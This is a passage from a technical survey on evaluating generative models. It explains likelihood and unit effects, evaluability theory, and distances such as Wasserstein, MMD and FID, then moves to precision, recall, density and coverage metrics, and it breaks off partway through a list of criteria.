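A density depends on the units. If a hospital records blood pressure in kilopascals instead of mmHg, the numbers become about 7.5 times smaller and the densities 7.5 times larger. Every generator's score then rises by ln 7.5, or about 2 nats. More generally, for any reversible change of variables h, the densities obey a rule that Arpogaus, Kneib and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Bernstein Normalizing Flows for Flexible Multivariate Density Regression with Interpretable Marginals*, use to build their models:

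density of y = density of h(y) × |det ∇h(y)|.

The last factor describes how much h stretches or squeezes the space around y. It depends on the record but not on the generator, so all generators' scores on the same test set shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. But the density of one record relative to another can change. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that, as a result, methods that flag low-density records as unusual can flag different records depending on how the data are expressed.

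Scores from different datasets are not comparable. The table shows average log-likelihoods, in nats, from *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (Papamakarios, Pavlakou and Murray, 2017) for a simple Gaussian model and the best model tested on each dataset.

| Dataset | Gaussian | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| POWER (household electricity) | −7.74 | 0.40 |
| GAS (chemical sensors) | −3.58 | 10.08 |
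| HEPMASS (particle collisions) | −27.93 | −15.15 |
| MINIBOONE (particle physics) | −37.24 | −11.68 |
| BSDS300 (image patches) | 96.67 | 156.36 |

The image model's score of 156 depends on the scale of the pixel values, so it does not mean that the model is better than the others. Each patch has 63 pixel values, which the researchers rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. On the original scale, from 0 to 256, the score would be lower by ln 256 for each value, which would bring it to about −193. The model's lead of about 60 nats over the Gaussian would not change.

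KL divergence does not depend on the units, but computing it requires the entropy of the real data, which is unknown. Likelihood also has no real-against-real score, because it rates a model's density and a second sample of real records does not come with one. The best POWER model beat the Gaussian by 8.14 nats, but these numbers do not show how far it is from perfect.

Discrete columns cause a worse problem. If a column contains only whole numbers, a model that treats it as continuous can put a very narrow peak on each of them. Making the peaks ten times narrower raises the density there tenfold and adds 2.3 nats per record to the log-likelihood, and there is no limit to how narrow the peaks can get. *Neural Likelihoods via Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2018) describes models that put very narrow peaks on repeated values in columns that were officially continuous. The paper calls their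 high test likelihoods an artefact.

To prevent this, Papamakarios and colleagues removed all discrete columns, along with columns that nearly duplicated others. *RNADE* (2013), on an earlier neural density model, had done the same. *Kernelised Normalising Flows* (2023) uses the same five datasets and describes further steps, such as dropping five HEPMASS columns with frequently repeated values and adding random noise to POWER so that few values coincide. These datasets come close to a real benchmark, but only because researchers removed what makes ordinary tables difficult. Removing the discrete columns from a patient table would take out sex, diagnosis and medication, and the remaining data would be of little use.

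Adding noise is a sound remedy if everyone does it the same way. Theis and colleagues show that with uniform noise as wide as the gap between whole numbers, the score on the noisy data can't exceed the log-likelihood of a corresponding discrete model on the original data, so narrow peaks no longer help a model's score. Another option for mixed tables is to add the model's log-probability for the diagnosis to its log-density for age given that diagnosis. But researchers then have to agree which columns count as discrete. If one team treats age in whole years as discrete and another treats it as continuous, their scores measure different things.

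### Whether a finite test set can decide

Suppose these barriers are gone and every generator reports exact probabilities in the same units. In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) asked whether a finite test set would then be enough to find the better of two generators.

Their definition involves a procedure that knows both generators' distributions and receives m real records. It must choose one of the two. Write f for the measure, with lower values being better. The measure is *evaluable* with factor c if, with high probability, the chosen generator satisfies

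f(chosen) ≤ c × f(other) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The number of records may depend on ε and on the permitted chance of failure, but it must be enough for every pair of generators and every real distribution. Evaluability is strong if c = 1. If no value of c works, the measure is not evaluable even in a weak sense. A stricter property is *estimability*, which requires a procedure that finds the value of the measure itself to within ε.

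KL divergence is not even weakly evaluable. Their proof uses three kinds of record, which could be common patients and two rare diseases, A and B. Suppose generator 1 gives disease A a probability of 1 in 100,000 and disease B practically none (smaller by a factor of e^200,000). Generator 2 does the reverse, and both give common patients the same probability. If generator 1 matches reality, its KL divergence is zero, and that of generator 2 is

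(1/100,000) × 200,000 = 2 nats.

This is about three times the score lost by ignoring the link between pressure and diagnosis. A test set of 1,000 patients has a 99% chance of containing neither disease, in which case the two generators get exactly the same score. If it contains one patient with disease A, generator 2 falls behind by 200 nats. The measured difference is usually 0 and occasionally 200 or more, but never close to the true value of 2. A million patients would be enough to detect this difference, but for any fixed size of test set, there could be an even rarer disease that it would usually miss.

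Rényi divergences, a family of measures with a parameter α > 1, fail for the same reason. They also compare the two probabilities of each record, and KL divergence is their limit as α approaches 1.

This is a worst-case result that relies on an extremely small probability. If both generators gave each disease a probability of at least 1 in a billion, the divergence in the example would fall below 0.0001 nats, and choosing the wrong generator would hardly matter. Smoothed versions of perplexity impose such a minimum. But the score then depends on the minimum chosen, which researchers would also have to agree on.

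A cruder repair, the *coverage profile*, fails because it cannot be reliably estimated from a test set. It is the share of real data to which a generator gives at most 1/N of the true probability. Take N = 2, and suppose 90% of patients are healthy but a generator makes only 45% of them healthy. Healthy patients then get exactly half their true probability, so the generator scores 0.9, which is very poor. If the true share were 89.99%, it would get a perfect score of 0. No test set of ordinary size can distinguish 90% from 89.99%. Aiyer and colleagues show that the coverage profile can be evaluated if no ratio of generated to true probability is too close to 1/N and every possible record has some minimum probability.

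### What simple and rich sets of tests can establish

The results are better for *integral probability metrics* (IPMs). An IPM starts from a set of tests, each of which gives a number to a record, and takes the largest difference between the average result on real data and the average under the generator:

d(P, Q) = largest value of |average of f under P − average of f under Q| over all tests f in the set.

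The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic from Shrivastava's study is an example of an integral probability metric (IPM). It uses the test "is the value at most t?" for every possible t. If the set of tests instead contains every possible yes-or-no question about a record, the IPM is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of records.

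Aiyer and colleagues show that what we can establish from a test set depends on how rich the set of tests is. For yes-or-no tests, they measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of records that the tests can divide in every possible way. The threshold tests have a VC dimension of 1, because no question of the form "is the age at most t?" gives yes for a patient of 60 and no for one of 30. If the VC dimension is finite, the IPM is estimable, and the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the dimension and to 1/ε².

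If the set is too rich, it contains questions such as "is this record on the list of test records?" The answer is yes for every test record and almost always no for a fresh one, so a naive comparison would show a huge difference even for a perfect generator. The IPM then cannot be estimated, but generators can still be ranked roughly, to within a factor of 3, which is the smallest factor any procedure can guarantee. If two generators have true distances of 0.05 and 0.20, the procedure will identify the better one with high probability given a large enough test set, since 0.20 is more than three times 0.05. If the distances are 0.05 and 0.12, it may choose the worse one.

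The factor of three comes from adding two distances. The procedure uses the test records to build an estimate of the real distribution, then chooses the generator closer to that estimate. Apart from small errors, the estimate is at most twice as far from the real distribution as the better generator is. The estimate is also no further from either generator than the real distribution is, so the distance from the chosen generator to the estimate is at most the better generator's distance from the real distribution. Together, these bounds put the chosen generator at most three times as far from the real distribution as the better one, again apart from small errors.

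In the follow-up *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) extended this to tests with graded results. Every IPM with bounded tests is either estimable or evaluable with a factor of exactly 3 at best. They also note that all such IPMs are estimable when the number of possible records is finite, with a sample size on the order of that number divided by ε². For ten yes-or-no columns, which allow 1,024 records, and ε = 0.05, this is about 400,000. For thirty columns, it is about 400 billion, so the guarantee has little practical use for wide tables.

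The tests also have to be bounded. A comparison of average treatment costs with no upper limit is not even weakly evaluable, because one extremely rare and expensive patient can determine the average. A researcher who chooses an IPM can avoid this rare-event problem, but the theory does not determine which tests to use. The researcher still has to decide which differences matter, and that was the source of much of the original disagreement.

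### When perplexity still helps

Perplexity is a rescaled likelihood, so it can't reliably rank generators by KL divergence. It can also misrank them by total variation distance, as in this example adapted from another construction by Aiyer and colleagues. Suppose 90% of real patients are healthy and 10% are ill.

| | Healthy | Ill | Impossible record | Total variation distance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
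| Reality | 90% | 10% | 0% | | |
| Generator 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Generator 2 | almost 100% | 1 in a billion | 0% | 0.1 | 7.9 |

Generator 1 has better perplexity than generator 2, even though half of its records are impossible, such as patients with negative blood pressure. Held-out data never contain impossible records, so they worsen perplexity only by taking probability away from real ones. Generator 2 almost never produces an ill patient, so each ill patient in the test set lowers its log-likelihood by about 21 nats.

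Perplexity does work if at least one of the two generators is already very good. Aiyer and colleagues require this generator's probability for every record to be within a small fraction Δ of the true probability. With on the order of 1/ε² test records, the generator with the lower perplexity then has a total variation distance from the true distribution at most ε larger than the other's. This works because the good generator scores almost as well as the true distribution would, and a generator far from the true distribution is very unlikely to match that score by chance.

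This gives some support to the common practice of comparing strong language models by perplexity, provided that they use the same text and tokenize it the same way. But the condition is strict, because Δ has to be of the order of ε². For a tolerance of 0.1, the good generator must have every probability right to within roughly 1%. A researcher can't confirm this without knowing the true probabilities, but can sometimes rule it out. For example, if both generators produce impossible records, neither meets the condition.

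## Why do distances between real and generated samples rank models differently?

Researchers who can't compute a generator's likelihood usually compare a sample of its records with a sample of real ones, mostly using one of five kinds of distance. Each kind discards different information when it simplifies the samples before comparing them, so the rankings can differ.

For example, suppose the real data have two normally distributed variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.8. Generator A reproduces each variable's distribution perfectly but makes the variables independent. Generator B has the right variances and correlation, but its means are +0.4 for the first variable and −0.4 for the second. Both generators produce normal distributions, so we can calculate their distances from the real data exactly.

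### One column at a time

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that records have to move to turn one sample into the other, if they move as little as possible. It is easy to compute for a single column. Sort the n real values x and the n generated values y, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, and average the gaps:

W = (1/n) × [|x₍₁₎ − y₍₁₎| + |x₍₂₎ − y₍₂₎| + … + |x₍ₙ₎ − y₍ₙ₎|].

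If the real ages are 28, 34 and 41 and the generated ages are 30, 34 and 50, the distance is (2 + 0 + 9)/3, or about 3.7 years. A table's score is usually the average distance over its columns.

The user has to choose a distance for each type of column and a way to combine them. *An Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data Generation Models* (Livieris, Alimpertis and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wasserstein distance for numeric columns and Cramér's V, a measure of association, for categorical ones. *Risk In Context* (Byun, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for numeric columns and a chi-squared comparison for categorical ones. If a generator gets the ages of 5% of patients wrong, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can't exceed 0.05, whether the ages are wrong by one year or by fifty. The Wasserstein distance grows with the size of the error, but it depends on the column's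 units, so incomes in dollars can outweigh ages in years. Livieris and colleagues warn that a few large values can dominate the average, so they rank the generators instead of averaging.

As in the earlier table of patients, these distances don't measure any relation between variables, so generator A scores a perfect 0 and generator B scores 0.4. Byun and colleagues also compare each pair of columns, which would reveal A's missing correlation.

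*Metrics for Inter-Dataset Similarity with Example Applications in Synthetic Data* (Rajabinasab, Lautrup and Zimek, 2025) proposes measures that compare whole tables using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. One measure adds up the differences between the real and generated data in the share of variance that each direction explains. In the example, 90% of the real variance lies along the line on which both variables rise together, and 10% along the line at right angles to it. For generator A the shares are 50% and 50%, so it scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Generator B scores a perfect 0 because the method subtracts the means first, and so misses the error in B's means that the column distances detect.

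### Sliced Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance also works for whole records, but finding the best pairing is slow. The time for an exact solution grows with the cube of the number of records, whereas sorting a single column takes little more than proportional time. The *sliced* Wasserstein distance takes advantage of this by projecting all records onto a random line, computing the one-dimensional distance there, and repeating this for many lines:

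SW² = average of W₂²(u·x, u·y) over random directions u.

Here u·x is the position of record x along the line, and W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that takes the square root of the average squared movement. For two normal distributions on a line, W₂² is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

Generator A has no error along the axes, because projecting onto an axis gives a single column, and A matches each column's distribution. Its largest error is along the diagonal on which one variable rises as the other falls. The real data have a standard deviation of 0.45 there and A has 1, which gives a squared distance of 0.31. Over all directions, A's squared distance averages 0.10. Generator B's varies between 0 and 0.32 and averages 0.16, so A is better by this measure.

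The user chooses the number of lines, or slices. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) found in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* that 100 slices were enough for a stable estimate, even with 1,000 variables. But slicing tends to miss differences that lie in only a few directions. If a generator shifts one of 1,000 variables by one standard deviation, the squared shift along a random line averages only 1/1,000. Using more lines gives a more precise estimate of this average but does not increase it.

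### The classifier two-sample test

Earlier sections described training a classifier to tell real records from generated ones. This is the classifier two-sample test, and its usual score is the accuracy on records held out from training:

accuracy = ½ × (share of real records identified as real + share of generated records identified as generated).

As with the AUC, an accuracy of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing, and 1 means it separates the samples perfectly. The best possible classifier has an accuracy of ½ + ½ × the total variation distance. In the example, it would reach 0.69 against generator A and 0.74 against generator B, so A is again better.

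Nobody has the best possible classifier in practice, so the user must choose one and train it well. Logistic regression, which misses relations between columns, would score 0.50 against A and 0.74 against B. Bischoff and colleagues show how a poor classifier can make a generator look better than it is. They fitted a single normal distribution to data from a mixture of normal distributions. The best possible accuracy was 0.65, but a neural network with too few training records or too few hidden units reached only about 0.5, which would have suggested that the generator was perfect.

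With many variables the test has the opposite problem, because small errors add up. If the variables are independent and a generator gets each mean wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best classifier is right 55% of the time with one variable, 65% with ten and 89% with 100. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two simple models to images of the handwritten digit 1. One model's images looked clearly better, but a strong classifier scored 1.0 against both, so the test could not rank them.

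Accuracy can also fall below 0.5, which may be a sign that the generative model is copying real records. If a generated record duplicates a real one, and one of the two is in the training set and the other in the test set, a classifier that memorises the first record's label will mislabel the second.

Recent papers on tables use different classifiers and report the results on different scales. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) uses logistic regression, while *XGenBoost* (2026) uses boosted decision trees and tries 32 settings to find a strong version. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) reports accuracy, and Livieris and colleagues report the AUC; 0.5 is the best score for both. *TabSCM* (2026) converts the AUC to 1 − (2 × AUC − 1), for which 1 is best, so an AUC of 0.8 would appear as 0.4.

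A trained classifier can also help find a generator's faults. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) recommends well-tuned boosted trees and applies explanation methods to their decisions to identify what distinguishes generated records from real ones.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a *kernel*, a function k that scores how similar two records are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel

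k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. MMD compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ are different real records, and y and y′ are different generated ones. If both samples come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from sampling noise, and the terms cancel out. With a Gaussian kernel, the exact MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so in principle it misses nothing.

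The user has to choose the width σ. The MMD approaches zero both when σ is tiny, because each record then resembles only itself, and when σ is huge, because all records then look alike. Most researchers set σ to the median distance between records, which Bischoff and colleagues found to be close to the best width on three artificial datasets. But the median can also be far too wide. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) used samples of 150 records with two variables to test whether two distributions differed by more than a set tolerance. The test detected the difference in 90% of trials when σ was 0.3 times the median, 33% when it was equal to the median, and 4% when it was twice the median.

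Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, derive what happens as the kernel gets wider. The leading term is

MMD² ≈ ‖difference in means‖² / σ²,

while errors in the covariances (the variances and the relations between variables) enter only in proportion to 1/σ⁴. A wide kernel is therefore much more sensitive to a shift than to a wrong correlation. With σ = 1, generator A's MMD² is 0.036 and generator B's is 0.085, about 2.4 times as large. With σ = 10, the values are 0.00006 and 0.0031, and B looks about 50 times worse than A, although neither generator has changed.

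The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), an MMD for images, uses the kernel (1 + x·y/d)³ instead, where d is the number of values in each record. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski show that its MMD² is exactly

(3/d)‖Δμ‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖².

The three terms measure differences in means, in average products of two values, and in average products of three values. This kernel has no width to set, but it cannot detect differences that leave all three averages unchanged.

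### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet distance summarises each sample by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and then computes the Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with those summaries. Researchers usually report the square:

F² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr[Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½].

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both distributions are widest and narrowest in the same directions, the second part is the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation along those directions. Generator A has standard deviations of 1 along both diagonals, where the real data have 1.34 and 0.45, so its score is 0.117 + 0.306 = 0.42. Generator B has the right covariances, so only the means contribute to its score. That score is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which makes B better than A by this distance.

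For complex data, the user must also choose an embedding. FID, the standard distance for images, represents each image by 2,048 numbers from the Inception network. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) describes versions that use other networks for images, video and protein structures. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) points out that scores are not comparable between papers that use different embeddings or different reference data.

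The Fréchet distance misses any difference that leaves means and covariances unchanged. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) therefore describes FID as a convenient stand-in for a Wasserstein distance between the embedded images. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started from 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until their Inception means and covariances matched those of a real reference set. The results still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 other real images scored a worse 58.6. The real images scored so poorly partly because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariances of 2,048 Inception features. An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such noise, since Chen optimised the images for this purpose, but the experiment shows that images can get a better FID than real ones without looking realistic.

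FID and KID also stay the same if you swap the real and generated samples, so they can't show whether a generator's output is too varied or not varied enough. Chen proposes a combined test, ZID, that reports this separately. On two image generators, ZID correctly identified a loss of diversity when users increased guidance, a setting that makes images match their labels more closely.

### Why the two generators change places

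The table collects the results for the example. Lower is better in every row.

| Distance from the real data | Generator A (no correlation) | Generator B (shifted means) | Better generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column-by-column Wasserstein | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| Squared sliced Wasserstein | 0.10 | 0.16 | A |
| Best possible classifier accuracy | 0.69 | 0.74 | A |
| Squared MMD, Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 | 0.036 | 0.085 | A |
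| Squared Fréchet | 0.42 | 0.32 | B |
| KL divergence from real data to generator | 0.51 | 0.80 | A |

The column distance and the Fréchet distance rank the models differently because only the Fréchet distance measures the correlation missing from A. The sliced Wasserstein distance also disagrees with the Fréchet distance, which is more surprising because the Fréchet distance is the full Wasserstein distance for normal distributions. The full distance adds up the errors in two perpendicular directions, while slicing averages over all directions. Slicing therefore halves B's score, from 0.32 to 0.16, but it cuts A's score to about a quarter because the missing correlation has almost no effect along lines close to the axes.

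KL divergence, the measure behind likelihood, disagrees with the Fréchet distance because it depends on how improbable the real records are under a generator, not on how far they would have to move. B raises the mean of one variable by 0.4 and lowers the other by 0.4, but in the real data the two variables nearly always rise and fall together. B therefore shifts the difference between them by 0.8, and that difference has a standard deviation of only 0.63. The shift is short, but it puts much of B's output where real records are rare. If B had raised both means by 0.4, its squared Fréchet distance would still be 0.32, but its KL divergence would be only 0.09, and B would be better by both measures.

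Suppose the first variable is a length, and a laboratory switches from centimetres to millimetres, which multiplies its values by 10. The squared Fréchet distance becomes 0.79 for A and 16.16 for B, so A is now better. B's first mean is off by 4 instead of 0.4, which contributes 16 to its squared distance. A's squared distance rises much less, because moving only the second variable can restore the correlation, which keeps the squared distance to at most 0.80. The KL divergences do not depend on units, so they stay at 0.51 for A and 0.80 for B.

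A researcher can avoid this reversal by first dividing each column by its standard deviation in the real data. But everyone else has to make the same choice, and scaling does not settle how much a missing correlation should count relative to a shifted mean.

### How many records the distances need

A distance may miss an error when samples are small but detect it with more data. Bischoff and colleagues tested this by comparing a two-variable mixture with a single normal distribution that had the same mean and covariance. The sliced Wasserstein distance, the classifier test and MMD failed to tell them apart with 50 records per sample, but gave stable results by 1,000. Fewer records were enough when the team used ten variables and shifted one of them by a standard deviation.

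They then kept 10,000 records and raised the number of variables from 5 to 1,000, still shifting only one. Only the classifier consistently detected the shift. The sliced distance did much better when every variable shifted. MMD was at a disadvantage because the team kept its kernel width fixed, which most people would adjust in practice. The classifier was also the slowest, taking 1,500 seconds, compared with 80 for MMD and 1.5 for the sliced distance.

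Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran similar tests on embeddings of real music, audio and images, mostly with 780 records per sample. They compared KID's cubic kernel with the default for audio, a Gaussian kernel of median width. Both kernels detected a small shift of the mean in all 20 runs. The researchers then rotated the cloud of records about its centre, which keeps the means and the total variance but changes how the variables relate. Rotating the two-variable example by 90 degrees would change its correlation from 0.8 to −0.8. The rotated records were at least as far from the originals in Wasserstein distance as the shifted ones, but neither kernel detected the rotation in more than 4 of 20 runs.

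More data helped the Gaussian kernel, which detected the rotation of image embeddings in every run with 10,000 records. The cubic kernel detected it in only 2 of 5 runs, even with 20,000. At the original sample size, a narrower Gaussian kernel was enough for music and audio, but images needed a kernel based on a different distance measure. No single kernel was best for all three. A test that combined many kernels worked on all three kinds of data, but took about 16 times as long as a test with one kernel.

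Some losses of diversity were hard to detect with any method. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski deleted half the records in the cluster whose removal moved the mean least, even the combined test and the Fréchet distance rarely detected the change. But nearly every kernel could distinguish the output of actual generators from real data. The choice of kernel therefore matters most for small samples and for close comparisons between generators. The researchers recommend that papers report the sample size and the kinds of change their distance can detect at that size.

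Small samples also bias the Fréchet distance, as mentioned earlier for FID. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that this bias can grow in proportion to d²/n, where d is the number of values in the embedding and n is the number of generated records. Doubling the size of the embedding can require four times as many records to keep the bias the same. They cite an artificial example with 2,048 dimensions in which even 50,000 samples consistently put two distributions in the wrong order.

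A known correction computes the distance on one third of the N records and again on the other two thirds, and combines the results:

corrected F² = 2 × F²(2N/3) − F²(N/3).

If the true value is 10 and the bias is N/n for a sample of n records, the two estimates are 11.5 and 13, and the formula gives 2 × 11.5 − 13 = 10. The actual bias also has smaller terms that the formula does not remove. Chen and colleagues extended the method to cancel more of them, and their version was about as accurate with 10,000 generated images as the older correction was with 50,000. They also developed an estimator that needs a number of records that grows only in proportion to d. These methods estimate the Fréchet distance more accurately, but the distance still depends only on means and covariances.

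MMD has a simple unbiased estimator, but *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* notes that the estimator is noisy in small samples and can be negative.

### Disagreements over actual generators

Scores can differ greatly even when researchers use the same distance on the same data. *A Standardized Framework For Evaluating Gene Expression Generative Models* (Rubbi, Di Francesco et al., 2026) surveyed 12 methods for generating the gene activity of single cells and found that no two used the same evaluation procedure. "Wasserstein distance" could mean an average over genes, an exact distance between whole cells, or an approximation to it. The distance between one generator's output and real cells was 104.3 using all 2,000 genes, 33.6 using 50 principal components, and 17.2 using 25. A test of one generator cannot show that the ranking would change, but it does show that comparing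 17.2 from one paper with 104.3 from another would be misleading.

*How Geometry Shapes Generative Model Evaluation on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) separates these two effects for data on curved surfaces such as spheres. Changing the definition of distance between two points often altered the scale of the scores more than the ranking. Switching between the Wasserstein distance, MMD and a measure of overall spread could change which generator ranked highest.

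Bischoff and colleagues compared two models of how long a monkey takes to decide which way a group of dots is moving. In the simpler model, the rate at which evidence accumulates and the amount needed for a decision stay constant, while in the other they vary. The sliced Wasserstein distance, MMD and the classifier test all ranked the more flexible model first. The classifier distinguished that model's samples from real ones with a median accuracy of about 0.5, which suggests a perfect match, but the other two distances still showed a gap. The test set had only about 200 real decision times, so the classifier may have had too little data to find the difference.

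The same team also compared a GAN with a version of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, on chest X-rays. Using an embedding from a network trained on X-rays, all four distances they tested, including the Fréchet distance, ranked the GAN first. Stable Diffusion's images were sharper than real X-rays and had unrealistic text in the corners. This time the classifier gave the harshest result. It easily separated even the GAN's images from real ones, while the other distances rated them as close to real. In both studies, the distances agreed on which model was better but disagreed on whether it was good enough.

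Different distances ranked the models differently when Bischoff and colleagues compared images from nine generators with the ImageNet test set. The two best models were GENIE, which is a diffusion model, and a consistency model, which is a faster relative of diffusion models. The table shows these two models' average scores over three random subsets of 40,000 images, with the better score in bold.

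| Distance | GENIE | Consistency model |
|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | **5.1** | 5.3 |
| MMD, polynomial kernel | **11,000** | 16,000 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.000070 | **0.000063** |
| MMD, linear kernel (means only) | 0.25 | **0.23** |
| Sliced Wasserstein | 0.023 | **0.022** |
| Classifier accuracy, nearest neighbours | 0.70 | **0.69** |
| Classifier accuracy, neural network | **0.72** | 0.77 |

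Several of these gaps are small, but the pattern makes sense. The Fréchet distance and the polynomial kernel both depend on the first two or three moments of the data, and both rank GENIE first. The two classifiers gave different results on the same test with the same embeddings.

The choice of distance mattered even more for Midjourney, a commercial generator. Among the other seven models, it had the second-best Fréchet distance, but the neural network distinguished its images from real ones with an accuracy of 0.95, the worst result for any model. These scores don't show which model's images people would like best, because every distance here compares the images with ImageNet.

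## Can realism, coverage and copying be scored separately?

A single distance can show that generated data differ from real data without showing how. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) compares four versions of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates photographic images of faces. One version produced good faces with limited variety, while another produced varied faces that were nearly all visibly distorted. The two had almost equal FIDs, although few users would want the second.

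A model can also get a good FID while missing most of the variety in the data. BigGAN, a generator of everyday images, missed much of the variation in photographs of lemons and broccoli but still had a good FID for both. Such photographs vary little, so leaving out most of that variation raises the FID only slightly.

### Precision and recall

*Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi et al., 2018) proposes splitting the score in two. *Precision* is the probability that a generated record falls in the region where real records occur, and *recall* is the probability that a real record falls in the region the generator can produce. A generator that always returns the same believable patient record has perfect precision but almost no recall.

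The original method gave a whole curve of trade-offs. Most later versions report only the two ends of such a curve, as Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024) explain in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*.

Nobody knows the true regions, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate them from samples. They draw a ball around each record, just large enough to reach its kth nearest neighbour in the same sample. The balls around the real records together stand for the real region, and those around the generated records for the generator's region. Then

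precision = share of generated records inside at least one real record's ball,

recall = share of real records inside at least one generated record's ball.

They used k = 3 and 50,000 images of each kind, which they first converted into embeddings.

This can go wrong when one real patient is far from the others. Suppose six real patients have systolic blood pressures of 110, 112, 115, 119, 124 and 180 mmHg, four generated patients have 113, 150, 200 and 230, and k is 2. The ball around 112 has a radius of only 3, but the ball around 180 has a radius of 61 because it must reach the second-nearest real patient, at 119. It runs from 119 to 241 and contains the generated patients at 150, 200 and 230. The one at 113 lies in other balls, so precision is 100%, although the other three are at least 20 mmHg from any real patient.

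Recall is also 100% because the generated patients are so far apart that the ball around 113 extends from 26 to 200 and contains every real patient.

### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, made two changes to limit the influence of such outliers. *Density* counts how many real balls contain each generated record, instead of asking whether any does. *Coverage* uses only the balls around real records, since generators tend to produce more outliers. With M generated records,

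density = (total number of real balls that contain each generated record, added up) / (k × M),

coverage = share of real records whose ball contains at least one generated record.

In the diagram, the generated patient at 113 lies in three real balls and the other three generated patients lie in one each, so density is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (2 × 4) = 0.75. The balls around 119 and 124 contain no generated patient, so coverage is 4/6, or 67%. Both scores are lower than before, but a density of 0.75 is still high for a generator with only one plausible record in four.

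The average density and coverage of a perfect generator can be calculated in advance. Its density averages exactly 1. A real record is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours in the two samples combined are all real. With equally large samples, each neighbour is real about half the time, so expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2ᵏ, or 0.969 for k = 5, whatever the type of data. Precision and recall have no such simple formula.

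But density has no upper limit, and records in crowded areas can compensate for bad ones. The patient at 113 contributed half of the total above. Coverage needs only one generated record to count a ball as covered, so a generator can produce a common type of patient far too rarely and still cover it.

### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, also take into account how typical each record is. The α-support of a distribution is the smallest region that holds a share α of it. *α-precision*, P_α, is the share of generated records inside the α-support of the real data. *β-recall*, R_β, is the share of real records inside the β-support of the generated data. A perfect generator puts half of its records in the region that holds the most typical half of real ones, so P_α = α for every α. The integrated score measures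 departures from this line:

integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 × ∫₀¹ |P_α − α| dα.

The formula for β-recall is the same. To find the α-support, Alaa and colleagues train a neural network that places typical real records near the centre of a sphere and unusual ones near its edge. They then use a smaller sphere around the same centre as the α-support.

*Creation begins with understanding* (2026) uses a simpler version from the SynthCity software library, which rescales the data and measures distances from their centre without the network. In the diagram, the real average is about 127 mmHg. Half of the real patients lie within 12 mmHg of it but no generated ones do, so P_0.5 is 0 instead of 0.5. This version does detect the bad generator, but it depends only on distance from the centre, so a generator could put every patient on one side of the average and still score perfectly. Papers that report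 "α-precision" may have used either version.

The integrated score also does not measure realism alone. If a generator always returns the most typical patient, P_α is 1 for every α, so the integral is 1/2 and the score is 0. A generator that returns only impossible patients has a P_α of 0 for every α and also scores 0. A low score can therefore mean no realism or no variety, an ambiguity the split was supposed to remove. *Beyond Distribution Matching* nevertheless reports α-precision as a measure of fidelity, as many papers on tabular data do.

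### Testing the measures

Each new pair fixed some problems in earlier ones, but researchers had rarely checked whether it brought others back. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar did so in *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (2025). Two of the three had helped to create α-precision, which was among the measures they tested. They wanted a measure to:

1. have a clear purpose, such as giving interpretable information about how generated data differ from real data;
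2. have few settings, with clear effects;
3. need no more data than researchers have, which they took to be 1,000 records;
4. have clear upper and lower limits;
5. ignore changes that do not affect quality, such as a change of units;
6. be quick enough to compute.

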